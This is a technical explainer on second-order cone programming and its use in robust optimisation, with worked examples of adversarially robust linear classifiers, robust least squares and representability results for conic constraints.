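# Second-order cone programming for adversarial and distributionally robust learning

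## What is a second-order cone program?

A second-order cone program (SOCP) is an optimisation problem whose constraints require the Euclidean length of one linear expression to be at most the value of another. The objective and any other constraints are linear. Linear programs are a special case, as are least squares and other problems that involve only convex quadratic functions. In machine learning, these constraints arise when a model has to work for every small change to its data, or for every probability distribution close to the observed one, because the worst case over a ball of possibilities is often a length.

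Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovski laid the foundations for solving second-order cone programs in a 1994 book on interior-point methods, which need a modest number of steps that each require a lot of computation. *Applications of second-order cone programming* (Lobo, Vandenberghe and colleagues, 1998) collected problems that engineers could write in this form, including filter and antenna design, trusses, the grip of a robot hand, investment portfolios, and linear programs with uncertain data. Many of its reformulations also appear in the *Modeling Cookbook* (2025) from MOSEK, a maker of optimisation software, which uses the name conic quadratic optimisation.

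### Linear classifiers, margins and norms

A spam filter can describe each email by a vector x of d numbers, called features. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for other emails. A linear classifier has a vector of weights w and an intercept b. It computes the score w·x + b, which is the weighted sum of the features plus b, and predicts the sign of the score. The product y(w·x + b) is called the margin. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means the score is far from zero, where the prediction would flip.

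Training chooses w and b from N labelled examples (x_i, y_i). The number of mistakes is hard to minimise because it jumps as w changes, so support vector machines, a classical family of classifiers, minimise the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)) instead. Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = −5. A spam email with features (2, 1) has margin 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 and loss 0. One with features (1, 0.6) has margin 0.4, so the classifier gets it right but the loss is still 0.6. One with features (1, 0.25) has margin −1, so the classifier gets it wrong and the loss is 2.

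Suppose someone alters the features so that the classifier sees x + δ instead of x. Limiting the change to size ε requires a norm to measure δ. A norm is a function that is zero only for the zero vector, doubles when the vector doubles, and is no larger for a sum of vectors than the total of their individual norms. The ℓ2 or Euclidean norm is ordinary length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, so a perturbation of size ε may shift every feature by ε, as when every pixel of an image becomes slightly lighter or darker. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, so a perturbation of size ε may change one feature by ε or spread that total over many features. These norms can differ greatly in high dimension. In an image of 784 pixels, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have Euclidean length 28ε, since √784 = 28.

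A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1 is the dual norm of w. For the Euclidean norm, the best δ points along w and the maximum is the length of w, so this norm is its own dual. El Ghaoui derives this from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in *Hyper-Textbook*. For the ℓ∞ norm, the best δ moves each feature by 1 in the direction of its weight's sign, so the dual is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. For the ℓ1 norm, the best δ changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual is the ℓ∞ norm. For w = (3, 4), the three dual norms are 5, 7 and 4. An adversary with radius ε can lower the margin by up to ε times the dual norm, which is why norms of w appear in the constraints of a robust training problem.

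### Convex problems

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. A convex problem minimises a convex function over a convex set. The hinge loss is convex in w and b because it is the larger of two linear functions, and its sum over all examples is also convex.

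In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global minimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove this in their *Convex Optimization* lecture slides. Suppose x is at least as good as every allowed point within distance R, but some allowed point y further away has a lower value. A point slightly along the line from x to y is also allowed, because the set is convex. Because the objective is convex too, the value at this point is at most a weighted average of the values at x and y, which is lower than the value at x. But the point is within distance R of x, which is a contradiction. A solver that can make no local improvement has therefore found the global optimum, a guarantee that training a neural network does not offer.

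### The cone and the standard form

The second-order cone is the set of pairs (u, t) in which the Euclidean length of the vector u is at most the number t:

‖u‖ ≤ t.

When u has two entries, we can draw the set in three dimensions, with u in the horizontal plane and t as the height. The points at height t form a disc of radius t, so the set is a solid cone that extends upward forever from the origin. The point (3, 4, 5) lies on its surface, and (3, 4, 4.9) lies just outside. The set is a convex cone, which means that it contains the sum of any two of its members and every non-negative multiple of each. The first property follows from the triangle inequality, and the second holds because multiplying u by a non-negative number multiplies its norm by the same number. Letchford and Parkes (2018), in *A guide to conic optimisation and its applications*, recall that the Greek astronomer Apollonius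 cut such a cone at various angles and obtained ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas. The cone is useful in optimisation because its slices can be curved regions, whereas linear programs allow only flat-sided ones.

In standard form an SOCP is the problem

minimise f·x subject to ‖A_i x + b_i‖ ≤ c_i·x + d_i for i = 1, …, m.

The vector x is unknown, while the vectors f, b_i and c_i, the matrices A_i and the numbers d_i are given. (These letters are traditional but clash with the classifier's, where w and b are the unknowns and the x_i are data.) Each constraint requires the pair (A_i x + b_i, c_i·x + d_i) to lie in a second-order cone. The cone is convex and both parts of the pair are linear in x plus a constant, so the allowed x form a convex set.

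Letchford and Parkes solve a small instance by hand, maximising x₁ subject to x₁ = x₂, x₃ + x₄ = 2, x₄ ≥ 0 and ‖(x₁, x₂)‖ ≤ x₃. Since x₃ can be at most 2, x₁² + x₂² can be at most 4, and the optimum is x₁ = x₂ = √2. The data are whole numbers but the answer is irrational, so a solver working with finitely many digits can only approximate it. Their second instance has no optimal point, because x₁ − √(x₁² + 1) approaches 0 as x₁ grows but never reaches it. In contrast, a linear program with whole-number data and a finite optimal value always has a rational optimal point.

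### Which constraints fit

A linear constraint is a special case of a second-order cone constraint. If A_i has no rows, the left side is zero and the constraint becomes 0 ≤ c_i·x + d_i. Linear constraints are enough to express the hinge loss. Each example i gets an extra variable ξ_i, called a slack, with the constraints ξ_i ≥ 0 and ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b). Minimising the sum of the slacks makes each one equal to the larger of its two bounds, which is the hinge loss.

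Taking a square root turns a convex quadratic constraint into a second-order cone constraint. For example, the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² ≤ 9 becomes ‖(x₁, 2x₂)‖ ≤ 3, where the right side is constant. In general, factoring Q = FᵀF turns the quadratic part x·Qx into ‖Fx‖², and completing the square absorbs linear terms. MOSEK notes that this can save storage. If there are n unknowns and F has only k rows, F takes kn numbers to store and Q about n²/2. For n = 10,000 and k = 50, F takes 500,000 numbers and Q about 50 million.

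A second-order cone program can also minimise a sum of norms, even though that objective is not linear. Suppose we want to place a depot at x to minimise its total distance to towns at p₁, p₂ and p₃. We introduce a variable t_i for each town and minimise t₁ + t₂ + t₃ subject to ‖x − p_i‖ ≤ t_i for each i. At the optimum, each t_i equals the distance to town i, since otherwise we could reduce it. Using a single t for all the towns minimises the largest distance instead. Lobo and colleagues show that the sum of the k largest norms can also be minimised with a second-order cone program, which covers the cases between these two.

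Products need a small piece of algebra. Take the constraint

u·u ≤ s t, with s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0,

the rotated cone. Since (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st, multiplying the constraint by 4 and moving a term across gives 4u·u + (s − t)² ≤ (s + t)². The left side is the squared length of the vector that lists 2u and then s − t, so the constraint is

‖(2u, s − t)‖ ≤ s + t,

an ordinary second-order cone constraint. The step back also works. Squaring recovers u·u ≤ s t, and the inequality |s − t| ≤ s + t forces both s and t to be non-negative. The name comes from the geometry: up to a scale factor, the new cone is the old one after a turn of 45 degrees.

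In the constraint ‖u‖² ≤ s t, setting u = w and s = 1 gives ‖w‖² ≤ t, which bounds the usual penalty on large weights. For w = (3, 4) and t = 25, the equivalent cone constraint is ‖(6, 8, −24)‖ ≤ 26, and both sides equal 26. Setting u = 1 gives 1 ≤ s t, so t is at least 1/s.

Nesterov and Nemirovski turned such tricks into a general notion. A set is second-order cone representable if finitely many second-order cone constraints describe it, possibly with extra unknowns. A function g is representable if the set of pairs (x, t) with g(x) ≤ t is representable. For example, to express t ≥ x^(3/2) for non-negative x, we can add an unknown s and require s² ≤ x and x² ≤ s t, with s and t non-negative. The first condition keeps s at or below √x, so the second forces t to be at least x²/√x = x^(3/2) when x is positive.

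Lobo and colleagues list operations that preserve representability. Intersections and sums of representable sets are representable, as are sums, maxima and non-negative multiples of representable functions. A modeller can therefore build a large problem from small representable parts without checking the whole. For example, the squared hinge loss can be represented with one extra variable p, the linear constraints p ≥ 0 and p ≥ 1 − y(w·x + b), and the rotated cone constraint p² ≤ t.

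Second-order cone constraints cannot represent exponentials or logarithms exactly, because they amount to polynomial inequalities, and eliminating the extra variables produces only more polynomial inequalities. Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b))), is convex but has no exact second-order cone form. MOSEK handles such functions with a separate exponential cone.

### Between linear and semidefinite programs

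Linear programs (LPs), second-order cone programs (SOCPs) and semidefinite programs (SDPs) all minimise a linear function over the points that satisfy given linear equations and lie in a convex cone K (Saunderson, 2019, *Limitations on the expressive power of convex cones without long chains of faces*). They differ in the choice of K. In an LP, K consists of the vectors with no negative entry. In an SOCP, K is a product of second-order cones. In an SDP, K consists of the symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalue, called positive semidefinite matrices.

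Every SOCP can be written as a semidefinite program (SDP), because the constraint ‖u‖ ≤ t holds exactly when a certain square matrix is positive semidefinite. This matrix has t along the diagonal, the entries of u down the last column and along the last row, and zeros elsewhere. Its largest and smallest eigenvalues are t + ‖u‖ and t − ‖u‖, and any others equal t. For u = (3, 4) and t = 5, the rows are (5, 0, 3), (0, 5, 4) and (3, 4, 5), and the eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 0. Lobo and colleagues advise against solving an SOCP this way, because SDP methods need far more computation per step.

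A semidefinite constraint on a 2×2 matrix can also be written as a second-order cone constraint. A symmetric matrix with diagonal entries s and t and off-diagonal entry u is positive semidefinite exactly when s and t are non-negative and u² ≤ s t, which is a rotated cone. Longer cones split into three-dimensional ones. For example, ‖(x₁, x₂, x₃)‖ ≤ t holds exactly when some r satisfies ‖(x₁, x₂)‖ ≤ r and ‖(r, x₃)‖ ≤ t. SOCPs are therefore the SDPs whose matrices break into 2×2 blocks. Adrian Lewis, and separately François Glineur, Pablo Parrilo and James Saunderson, asked whether enough 2×2 blocks could express a semidefinite constraint on a larger matrix.

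Fawzi (2016), in *On representing the positive semidefinite cone using the second-order cone*, proved that no finite number of second-order cones, with any number of extra unknowns, can represent the 3×3 positive semidefinite matrices, the smallest size for which this fails. By a theorem of Gouveia, Parrilo and Thomas, a representation with k cones would let us write a certain table of non-negative numbers as a sum of k simpler non-negative tables, one per cone. Each entry of a simpler table is the inner product of a row vector and a column vector, both from a three-dimensional second-order cone. Fawzi takes a part of the original table with columns 1 to n and one row for each pair of columns, where an entry is zero exactly when its column belongs to its row's pair. Each simpler table must be zero in the same places. In a three-dimensional second-order cone, all the vectors at right angles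 to a given non-zero vector lie on one ray, so any row of a simpler table that is not entirely zero forces the two columns in its pair to be proportional. Fawzi uses this to show that among any 3m² columns there are m for which a given simpler table is zero in those columns and the rows for pairs of them. Repeating this for each of the k tables leaves a smaller set of columns on which they are all zero. If n is large enough, the original table still has positive entries there, which is a contradiction.

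Some slices of the cone of 3×3 positive semidefinite matrices can still be represented with second-order cones. *Second-order cone representable slices of the positive semidefinite cone of size three* (Averkov, 2019) determines which ones. The symmetric 3×3 matrices form a six-dimensional space, and a slice is the part of the semidefinite cone that satisfies given linear equations on the entries. Every slice of dimension four or less is representable using two three-dimensional second-order cones. Five-dimensional slices, which are defined by a single equation, are representable only in some cases. Matrices whose first two diagonal entries are equal have a second-order cone form, but those whose first diagonal entry is the sum of the other two do not. The correlation matrices of three variables, which have ones on the diagonal, are representable.

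Saunderson showed that no finite product of smooth cones, meaning cones whose boundary has no flat pieces beyond its rays, represents the 3×3 semidefinite matrices, so the obstacle is not specific to Euclidean length. Curved sets with simpler faces are easier to represent. *Second-order cone representation for convex subsets of the plane* (Scheiderer, 2020) proved that every closed convex region of the plane described by polynomial inequalities is representable. *Smooth hyperbolicity cones are second-order cone representable* (Scheiderer, 2025) extended this to bounded convex sets of any dimension that are described by polynomial inequalities and have a smooth boundary that curves strictly outward everywhere. The theorem does not bound the number of cones, so a representation may be too large to use.

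These results all concern exact equivalence, but LPs can also approximate SOCPs efficiently. Aharon Ben-Tal and Nemirovski proved that an LP needs only on the order of n log(1/τ) unknowns to approximate an SOCP with n unknowns to any accuracy τ. According to Letchford and Parkes, Braun and colleagues proved that neither LPs nor SOCPs can approximate SDPs as compactly.

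## Why does a norm-ball perturbation lead to a second-order cone?

Suppose the spam filter must give an email a margin of at least 1 even after someone changes its features. Without any change, the requirement is y(w·x + b) ≥ 1, which is linear in the unknowns w and b. If an adversary may add any δ of Euclidean length at most ε, the requirement becomes

y(w·(x + δ) + b) ≥ 1 for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

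Each δ gives one linear constraint on w and b, so there are infinitely many constraints and a solver cannot take them as a list. They all hold if the tightest one holds, so it is enough to find the δ that lowers the margin most.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin falls by at most ε‖w‖, and the perturbation δ = −yεw/‖w‖ lowers it by exactly that much. The infinite family is therefore equivalent to the single constraint

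ε‖w‖ ≤ y(w·x + b) − 1.

The left side is the length of a vector that is linear in the unknowns, and the right side is a linear function of the unknowns plus a constant, so this is a second-order cone constraint.

In robust optimisation, the uncertainty set is the set of allowed perturbations, and the robust counterpart is the ordinary problem equivalent to the infinite family. In 1973, Allen Soyster studied linear programs whose uncertainty sets let every coefficient take its worst value at once, and the robust counterpart was again a linear program. According to *Robust Optimization*, by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, only two more publications followed in the next two decades, until several groups revived the subject around 1997. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that if the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid, or the intersection of finitely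 many ellipsoids, the robust counterpart of a linear program is a second-order cone program.

### The same classifier under three norms

The derivation used the Euclidean norm only to find the largest value of w·δ, so for any other norm, the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖ in the constraint. Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and ε = 0.5. The classifier gives the spam email x = (2, 1) a score of 5.

| Norm that limits δ | Worst δ | Fall in score | Worst score | Robust counterpart |
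|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.5 | SOCP |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | 1.5 | LP |
| ℓ1 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 3 | LP |

The worst ℓ2 perturbation moves the email to (1.7, 0.6), where the score is 5.1 + 2.4 − 5 = 2.5. The ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, which contains the ℓ1 ball, so the worst-case drop in score is largest for ℓ∞ and smallest for ℓ1. Dividing the original score by the dual norm of the weights gives the smallest radius at which the adversary can bring the score to zero. This radius is 1 for ℓ2, about 0.71 for ℓ∞ and 1.25 for ℓ1.

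The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls have flat sides, so their robust counterparts need only linear constraints. For the ℓ∞ ball, we add a variable u_j for each feature, require −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j, and use the sum of the u_j in place of the ℓ1 norm. With 784 features this takes 1,568 extra inequalities. Writing one constraint for each corner of the ball would take 2^784 constraints, or about 10^236. For the ℓ1 ball, a single variable u with −u ≤ w_j ≤ u for every j is enough.

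### Ellipsoids, budgets and other sets

A ball limits changes to all features equally, but some features may be easier to change than others. An ellipsoid can set different limits. Let δ = Pu, where u is any vector of length at most 1 and P is a symmetric matrix that stretches the unit ball into the ellipsoid. Since w·Pu = (Pw)·u, the score falls by at most ‖Pw‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This bound is again the length of a vector that is linear in w.

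For example, suppose P is diagonal and the adversary can change the first feature by up to 0.5 and the second by up to 0.1. Then Pw = (1.5, 0.4), which has length 1.55, so the worst score is 3.45. The worst perturbation, about (−0.48, −0.03), falls almost entirely on the first feature, although the second has the larger weight. If the adversary cannot change the second feature at all, the second diagonal entry of P is zero and the ellipsoid is flat.

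Lobo and colleagues interpret the term ‖Pw‖ as a penalty that discourages large weights in uncertain directions. They also note a converse: when b = 0, the constraint ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ c·x + d is the robust counterpart of the linear constraint 0 ≤ c·x + d, with the coefficient vector ranging over an ellipsoid centred at c. Many second-order cone programs are therefore linear programs with uncertain coefficients, even if the modeller did not intend them that way.

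For other sets, conic duality replaces Cauchy–Schwarz. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that if the perturbation set consists of the points where certain linear expressions lie in a cone K, then the robust counterpart uses the dual cone of K. The dual cone contains the vectors whose inner product with every member of K is non-negative. If K is not polyhedral, the result also requires a point in the set that satisfies the description strictly. The cone of non-negative vectors, the second-order cone and the cone of positive semidefinite matrices are each their own dual. A polyhedral set therefore gives an LP, a set described by second-order cones gives an SOCP, and a set described by semidefinite constraints gives an SDP. The size of the robust counterpart grows polynomially with the size of the set's description.

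Under budgeted uncertainty, the adversary may, for example, change each feature by at most 0.5 and all features by at most 0.75 in total, so δ lies in both an ℓ∞ ball and an ℓ1 ball. If we split the weights as w = z + v, then w·δ = z·δ + v·δ is at most 0.5 times the ℓ1 norm of z plus 0.75 times the ℓ∞ norm of v. Any split gives a valid bound, and by duality the best split gives the exact maximum. For w = (3, 4), the best split is z = (0, 1) and v = (3, 3), which gives 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75. The adversary achieves this by moving the second feature by 0.5 and the first by 0.25. The solver optimizes over the split and the weights together, and the problem is an LP. If a Euclidean ball replaces the ℓ1 ball, splitting the weights in the same way gives an SOCP.

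### Other ℓp balls

The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute entries. For p between 1 and infinity, its dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ3 ball leads to the ℓ1.5 norm of w, which is 5.58 for w = (3, 4), so the score in the example falls to 2.21. The constraint that the ℓq norm of w is at most t defines a q-order cone, and the second-order cone is the case q = 2.

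If q is a fraction r/s in lowest terms, second-order cones can still represent this constraint. Blanco, Magron and Martínez-Antón (2025), in *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs*, use a known construction with about log₂ r rotated cones for each feature. For q = 3/2 this gives two cones per feature, the same number used for x^(3/2) above. An ordinary SOCP solver can therefore handle these norms with extra variables.

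The paper bounds the time needed to decide exactly whether m linear inequalities with integer coefficients have a solution in a p-order cone with n + 1 unknowns, where p = r/s. Rewriting the problem as an SDP and applying a known theorem gives a bound of m(n log r)^(O((n log r)²)) arithmetic operations, where O hides a constant factor. Working with the cone directly lowers this to the smaller of [r(m + n)]^(O(n)) and m(rn)^(O(n²)). For the second-order cone, the bound is m·k^(O(k)), where k is the smaller of m and n.

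These bounds are exponential in the dimension, so they are little help in estimating the work needed to solve a training problem with thousands of features. Exact answers take a lot of computation because a system with no solution may come extremely close to having one, and a solver needs enough precision to tell the difference. An approximate solution takes much less computation. The interior-point bound that Blanco and colleagues quote for the second-order cone grows polynomially in m and n and with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

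### Robust least squares

So far, the uncertain data have been the coefficients of one linear constraint. In regression, errors can affect every measurement at once. Least squares chooses coefficients x to make the residual ‖Ax − b‖ small, where each row of A holds the features of one example and b holds the targets. (In this part x is the unknown and b is data.) El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, let the whole data matrix [A b] vary and minimised the worst residual.

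Suppose that the error matrix [ΔA Δb] has norm at most ρ, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. The perturbed residual vector is

(A + ΔA)x − (b + Δb) = (Ax − b) + [ΔA Δb](x, −1).

The last term has length at most ρ times the length of (x, −1), which is √(‖x‖² + 1). By the triangle inequality, the residual is at most

‖Ax − b‖ + ρ√(‖x‖² + 1).

An error matrix achieves this bound if it maps (x, −1) to a vector of length ρ√(‖x‖² + 1) in the direction of Ax − b, and maps every vector orthogonal to (x, −1) to zero. This matrix has rank one, so its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is also ρ. Limiting the Frobenius norm instead therefore gives the same worst residual. This residual is a sum of two Euclidean norms, so minimising it is an SOCP with two cones.

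For one coefficient x and two examples that both have feature 1 and have targets 1 and 3, ordinary least squares gives x = 2 and a residual norm of 1.41. With ρ = 0.5, the worst-case residual norm of this solution is 2.53. The robust solution is x ≈ 1.68, which raises the residual norm on the observed data to 1.48 and lowers the worst-case norm to 2.46.

The robust solution is smaller because it is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, or ridge regression, which adds a multiple of ‖x‖² to the squared residual. If the residual is not zero, setting the derivative of the worst residual to zero gives

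(AᵀA + μI)x = Aᵀb, with μ = ρ‖Ax − b‖/√(‖x‖² + 1).

This is the ridge regression equation, except that the error bound ρ determines the weight μ, which a user of ridge regression has to choose. El Ghaoui and Lebret give this as an advantage of their method, together with an exact bound on the worst residual. They also show that the method takes about as much computation as one singular value decomposition of A. After that, solving the equation for any μ takes little work, so only a search over μ remains. Lobo and colleagues point out that the SOCP form becomes useful when x has to satisfy further constraints, such as having no negative entries.

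Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues solved a similar problem the same year in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties* (1997). They contrasted their approach with total least squares, an older method for errors in A that sets no explicit limit on the size of the errors and may correct for larger ones than the user believes possible.

A different limit on the errors in A gives a different penalty. If each column of A may change by a vector of length at most c, then in the worst case all the changes lengthen the residual in the same direction, and the penalty is c times the ℓ1 norm of x. This is the penalty of the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes a new proof, based on this equivalence, that Lasso solutions are sparse. If the rows of A vary separately, each within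 its own ellipsoid, the largest possible residual on row i is |a_i·x − b_i| + ‖P_i x‖, and minimising the root of the sum of the squares of these residuals is again an SOCP.

### When the uncertain constraint is already a cone

Robust least squares stays within second-order cones because the error matrix can add a vector of a given length in any direction, including that of the residual. This is no longer possible when the errors have more structure. Suppose the constraint is ‖Ax − b‖ ≤ t and the true matrix is A + η₁A₁ + … + η_pA_p, where the matrices A_j are known and the vector η has length at most 1. The residual is then r + Gη, where r = Ax − b and the columns of G are A_j x. Its possible values form an ellipsoid around r, and the distance from the origin to the ellipsoid's farthest point has no simple formula.

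The S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, gets around this. We need t² − ‖r + Gη‖² ≥ 0 whenever 1 − ‖η‖² ≥ 0. According to the S-lemma, this holds exactly when some number λ ≥ 0 satisfies

t² − ‖r + Gη‖² ≥ λ(1 − ‖η‖²) for every η.

Now η is unrestricted, and a quadratic function is non-negative everywhere exactly when a certain matrix of its coefficients is positive semidefinite. Ben-Tal and colleagues rearrange this condition into a matrix whose entries are linear in x, t and a rescaled λ, so the robust counterpart is an SDP. With k examples, the matrix has k + p + 1 rows. Fawzi's theorem rules out a general method for converting such matrix constraints into second-order cone constraints, although particular ones may be convertible.

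If every entry of A can vary independently within its own interval, the problem remains an SOCP because all the residuals can reach their largest absolute values at once. For row i, the largest value is |a_i·x − b_i| plus the sum over j of δ_ij|x_j|, where δ_ij is the half-width of the interval for entry (i, j). Linear constraints keep a variable z_i at or above this value, and the cone constraint ‖z‖ ≤ t then bounds the worst-case norm of the residual vector by t.

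Intervals become much harder to handle when one uncertain quantity affects several entries. An example in the same book has the uncertain vector Bζ, where B is positive semidefinite and each entry of ζ lies between −1 and 1. Checking whether its ℓ1 norm can exceed 1 means maximising ζ·Bζ over that box. The maximum lies at a corner, but the number of corners doubles with each entry of ζ, and the problem is NP-hard. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002), in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, report the same difficulty for cone constraints when the uncertainty set is a box or an intersection of ellipsoids, and construct an SDP that approximates the robust counterpart.

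Robust least squares is still tractable for some intersections of uncertainty sets. In *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints*, Jeyakumar and Li (2013) consider an error matrix that lies in a Frobenius-norm ball and also satisfies linear inequalities. They prove that the robust counterpart is an SDP if there are more examples than linearly independent inequalities and some error matrix strictly satisfies the norm bound and all the inequalities. For a linear constraint, by contrast, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's theorem covers the intersection of any finite number of ellipsoids.

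### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A robust solution might give up a lot of performance for little benefit, since the worst perturbation in a ball may be very unlikely. In some problems, however, random errors also do serious damage. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski's book examines PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables from the public NETLIB test collection. Changing the coefficients of one constraint by at most 0.1% can make the usual optimal solution violate that constraint by 450% of its right side. Random changes of the same size violated it half the time, and the average violation was 125%. For every problem in the collection, protecting the solution against 0.1% errors worsened the objective by less than 1%.

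The loss from requiring robustness can be larger. In another example from the book, a plant makes two drugs from two raw materials, whose active agent content varies by up to 0.5% in one and 2% in the other. The robust plan earns $8,295, 6% less than the $8,820 the ordinary plan would earn with no variation. But if the content varies unfavorably, the ordinary plan may earn only $6,929. The robust plan avoids this drop by buying only the more predictable material.

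The modeller also chooses the uncertainty set, and the penalty depends on both its size and its shape. Doubling ε doubles the penalty ε‖w‖. To see the effect of shape, suppose that each of 784 pixels may change by up to ε, and compare this ℓ∞ ball with the smallest Euclidean ball that contains it, which has radius 28ε. If all the weights are equal, the two sets give the same penalty. If only one weight is non-zero, the Euclidean ball gives a penalty 28 times as large, because it includes perturbations that change a single pixel by 28ε.

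Ben-Tal and Nemirovski illustrate the effect of the uncertainty set's shape with an investor who divides one dollar among 150 shares. The expected value of a share after a year rises from about 1.15 dollars for the first to 1.20 for the last, but the possible deviation σ_i also rises, from 0.024 to 0.29. Putting everything into the last share gives the highest expected value, but in their simulation model it loses 9% of the money half the time. If the uncertainty set is a box, which allows every share to take its lowest value at once, the robust choice is to buy only the first share, which guarantees about 1.13 dollars.

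The box can be replaced with an ellipsoid whose half-width for share i is θσ_i. The robust counterpart then maximises the expected value minus θ√(σ₁²x₁² + … + σ₁₅₀²x₁₅₀²), where x_i is the amount put into share i. For θ = 1.5 the solution spreads the money equally, with an expected value of about 1.175 and a worst value over the ellipsoid of 1.15. This portfolio never earned less than 11% in 3,600 simulated years in which each share independently ended at one of its two extremes. Its returns had a standard deviation of 0.017, against 0.29 for the last share alone. Every simulated outcome lay outside the ellipsoid, at a distance of √150 ≈ 12.2 from its centre on the scale where the ellipsoid has radius 1.5. The portfolio still did well because the gains and losses of 150 independent shares mostly cancelled.

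The robust counterpart can still be too conservative when one uncertain number appears in several constraints. One example has non-negative variables x₁ and x₂ with x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the constraints a·x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + (2 − a)x₂ ≥ 1, where a lies between 1/2 and 3/2. There is a solution for each value of a, namely (1, 0) if a is at least 1 and (0, 1) otherwise. But no single solution works for all values of a, so the robust counterpart has none. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that the robust counterpart has the same optimal value as the worst problem obtained by fixing the uncertain data, if the data of different constraints vary independently and all solutions lie in a bounded region. Adversarial changes to training data satisfy the independence condition if the adversary perturbs each example separately.

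## When does training a robust linear model need a cone program?

Protecting one email against a Euclidean perturbation takes one second-order cone. A training set has N emails, and the number of cones in the whole training problem depends on how the adversary may spread changes over them. An ordinary support vector machine solves

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + ξ₁ + … + ξ_N subject to y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i,

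where λ sets the penalty on large weights and the slacks ξ_i stand for the hinge losses. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this problem does not need a cone solver.

### A separate ellipsoid for each example

If example i may lie anywhere in the ellipsoid of points x_i + P_i u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, the constraint on it becomes

‖P_i w‖ ≤ y_i(w·x_i + b) − 1 + ξ_i.

The vector P_i w has d entries, so this cone has dimension d + 1, and the training problem contains N such cones. If the ellipsoids have different shapes, the lengths ‖P_i w‖ are different functions of w, and each needs its own cone.

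Missing data lead to such ellipsoids. If an email has no value for one feature, we can fill in an estimate, but the estimate may be far off. The email's ellipsoid is therefore long in the direction of the missing feature and short in the others, and emails that lack different features have ellipsoids long in different directions. *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data* (Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola, 2004) models each example as a normal distribution instead of a single point. The resulting SOCP outperformed simply filling in the missing values. *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data* (Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola, 2006) extends the method to regression and, since the covariances determine the ellipsoids, to any distribution with finite second moments.

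The cone program becomes hard to solve when the training set is large. *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers* (Couellan and Jan, 2017) states that an interior-point method for a problem with s cones takes on the order of √s·log(1/τ) iterations to reach accuracy τ, with about s³ operations in each. Here s is N + 1 for N training examples, so doubling the training set multiplies the bound on total operations by about 11. Memory is also a problem, since storing the ellipsoids for 60,000 images of 784 pixels as full matrices P_i would take about 37 billion numbers. Couellan and Jan consider the SOCP satisfactory for small and medium problems and use stochastic gradient methods for large ones.

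### One shape for every example

If every example may move by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, the same number ‖w‖ appears in all N constraints. A single extra variable t can stand in for it:

minimise ξ₁ + … + ξ_N subject to ‖w‖ ≤ t, y_i(w·x_i + b) − εt ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Lowering t makes the constraints on the examples easier to satisfy, so we can always lower it to ‖w‖. The problem therefore has the same solutions as the version with N cones. For the 60,000 images, one cone of dimension 785 replaces 60,000 cones, and the other constraints are linear. Adding the usual penalty on ‖w‖² requires one more small cone.

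The radius can vary between examples without adding cones, because replacing ε with ε_i keeps the constraints linear in w, b, t and the slacks. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) and *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) both give each example its own radius. If the examples share an ellipsoid, the cone constraint is ‖Pw‖ ≤ t. The problem needs many cones only when the shape of the uncertainty set differs between examples.

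For ℓ∞ perturbations, t bounds the ℓ1 norm of w, so without a quadratic penalty the whole training problem is an LP. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) trains linear classifiers with an LP and non-linear ones with an SOCP. It reports results comparable to the state of the art on the MNIST and CIFAR10 image benchmarks, without generating adversarial examples during training. The variable t also works with other losses. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses it for logistic loss, where the perturbations still add only one cone.

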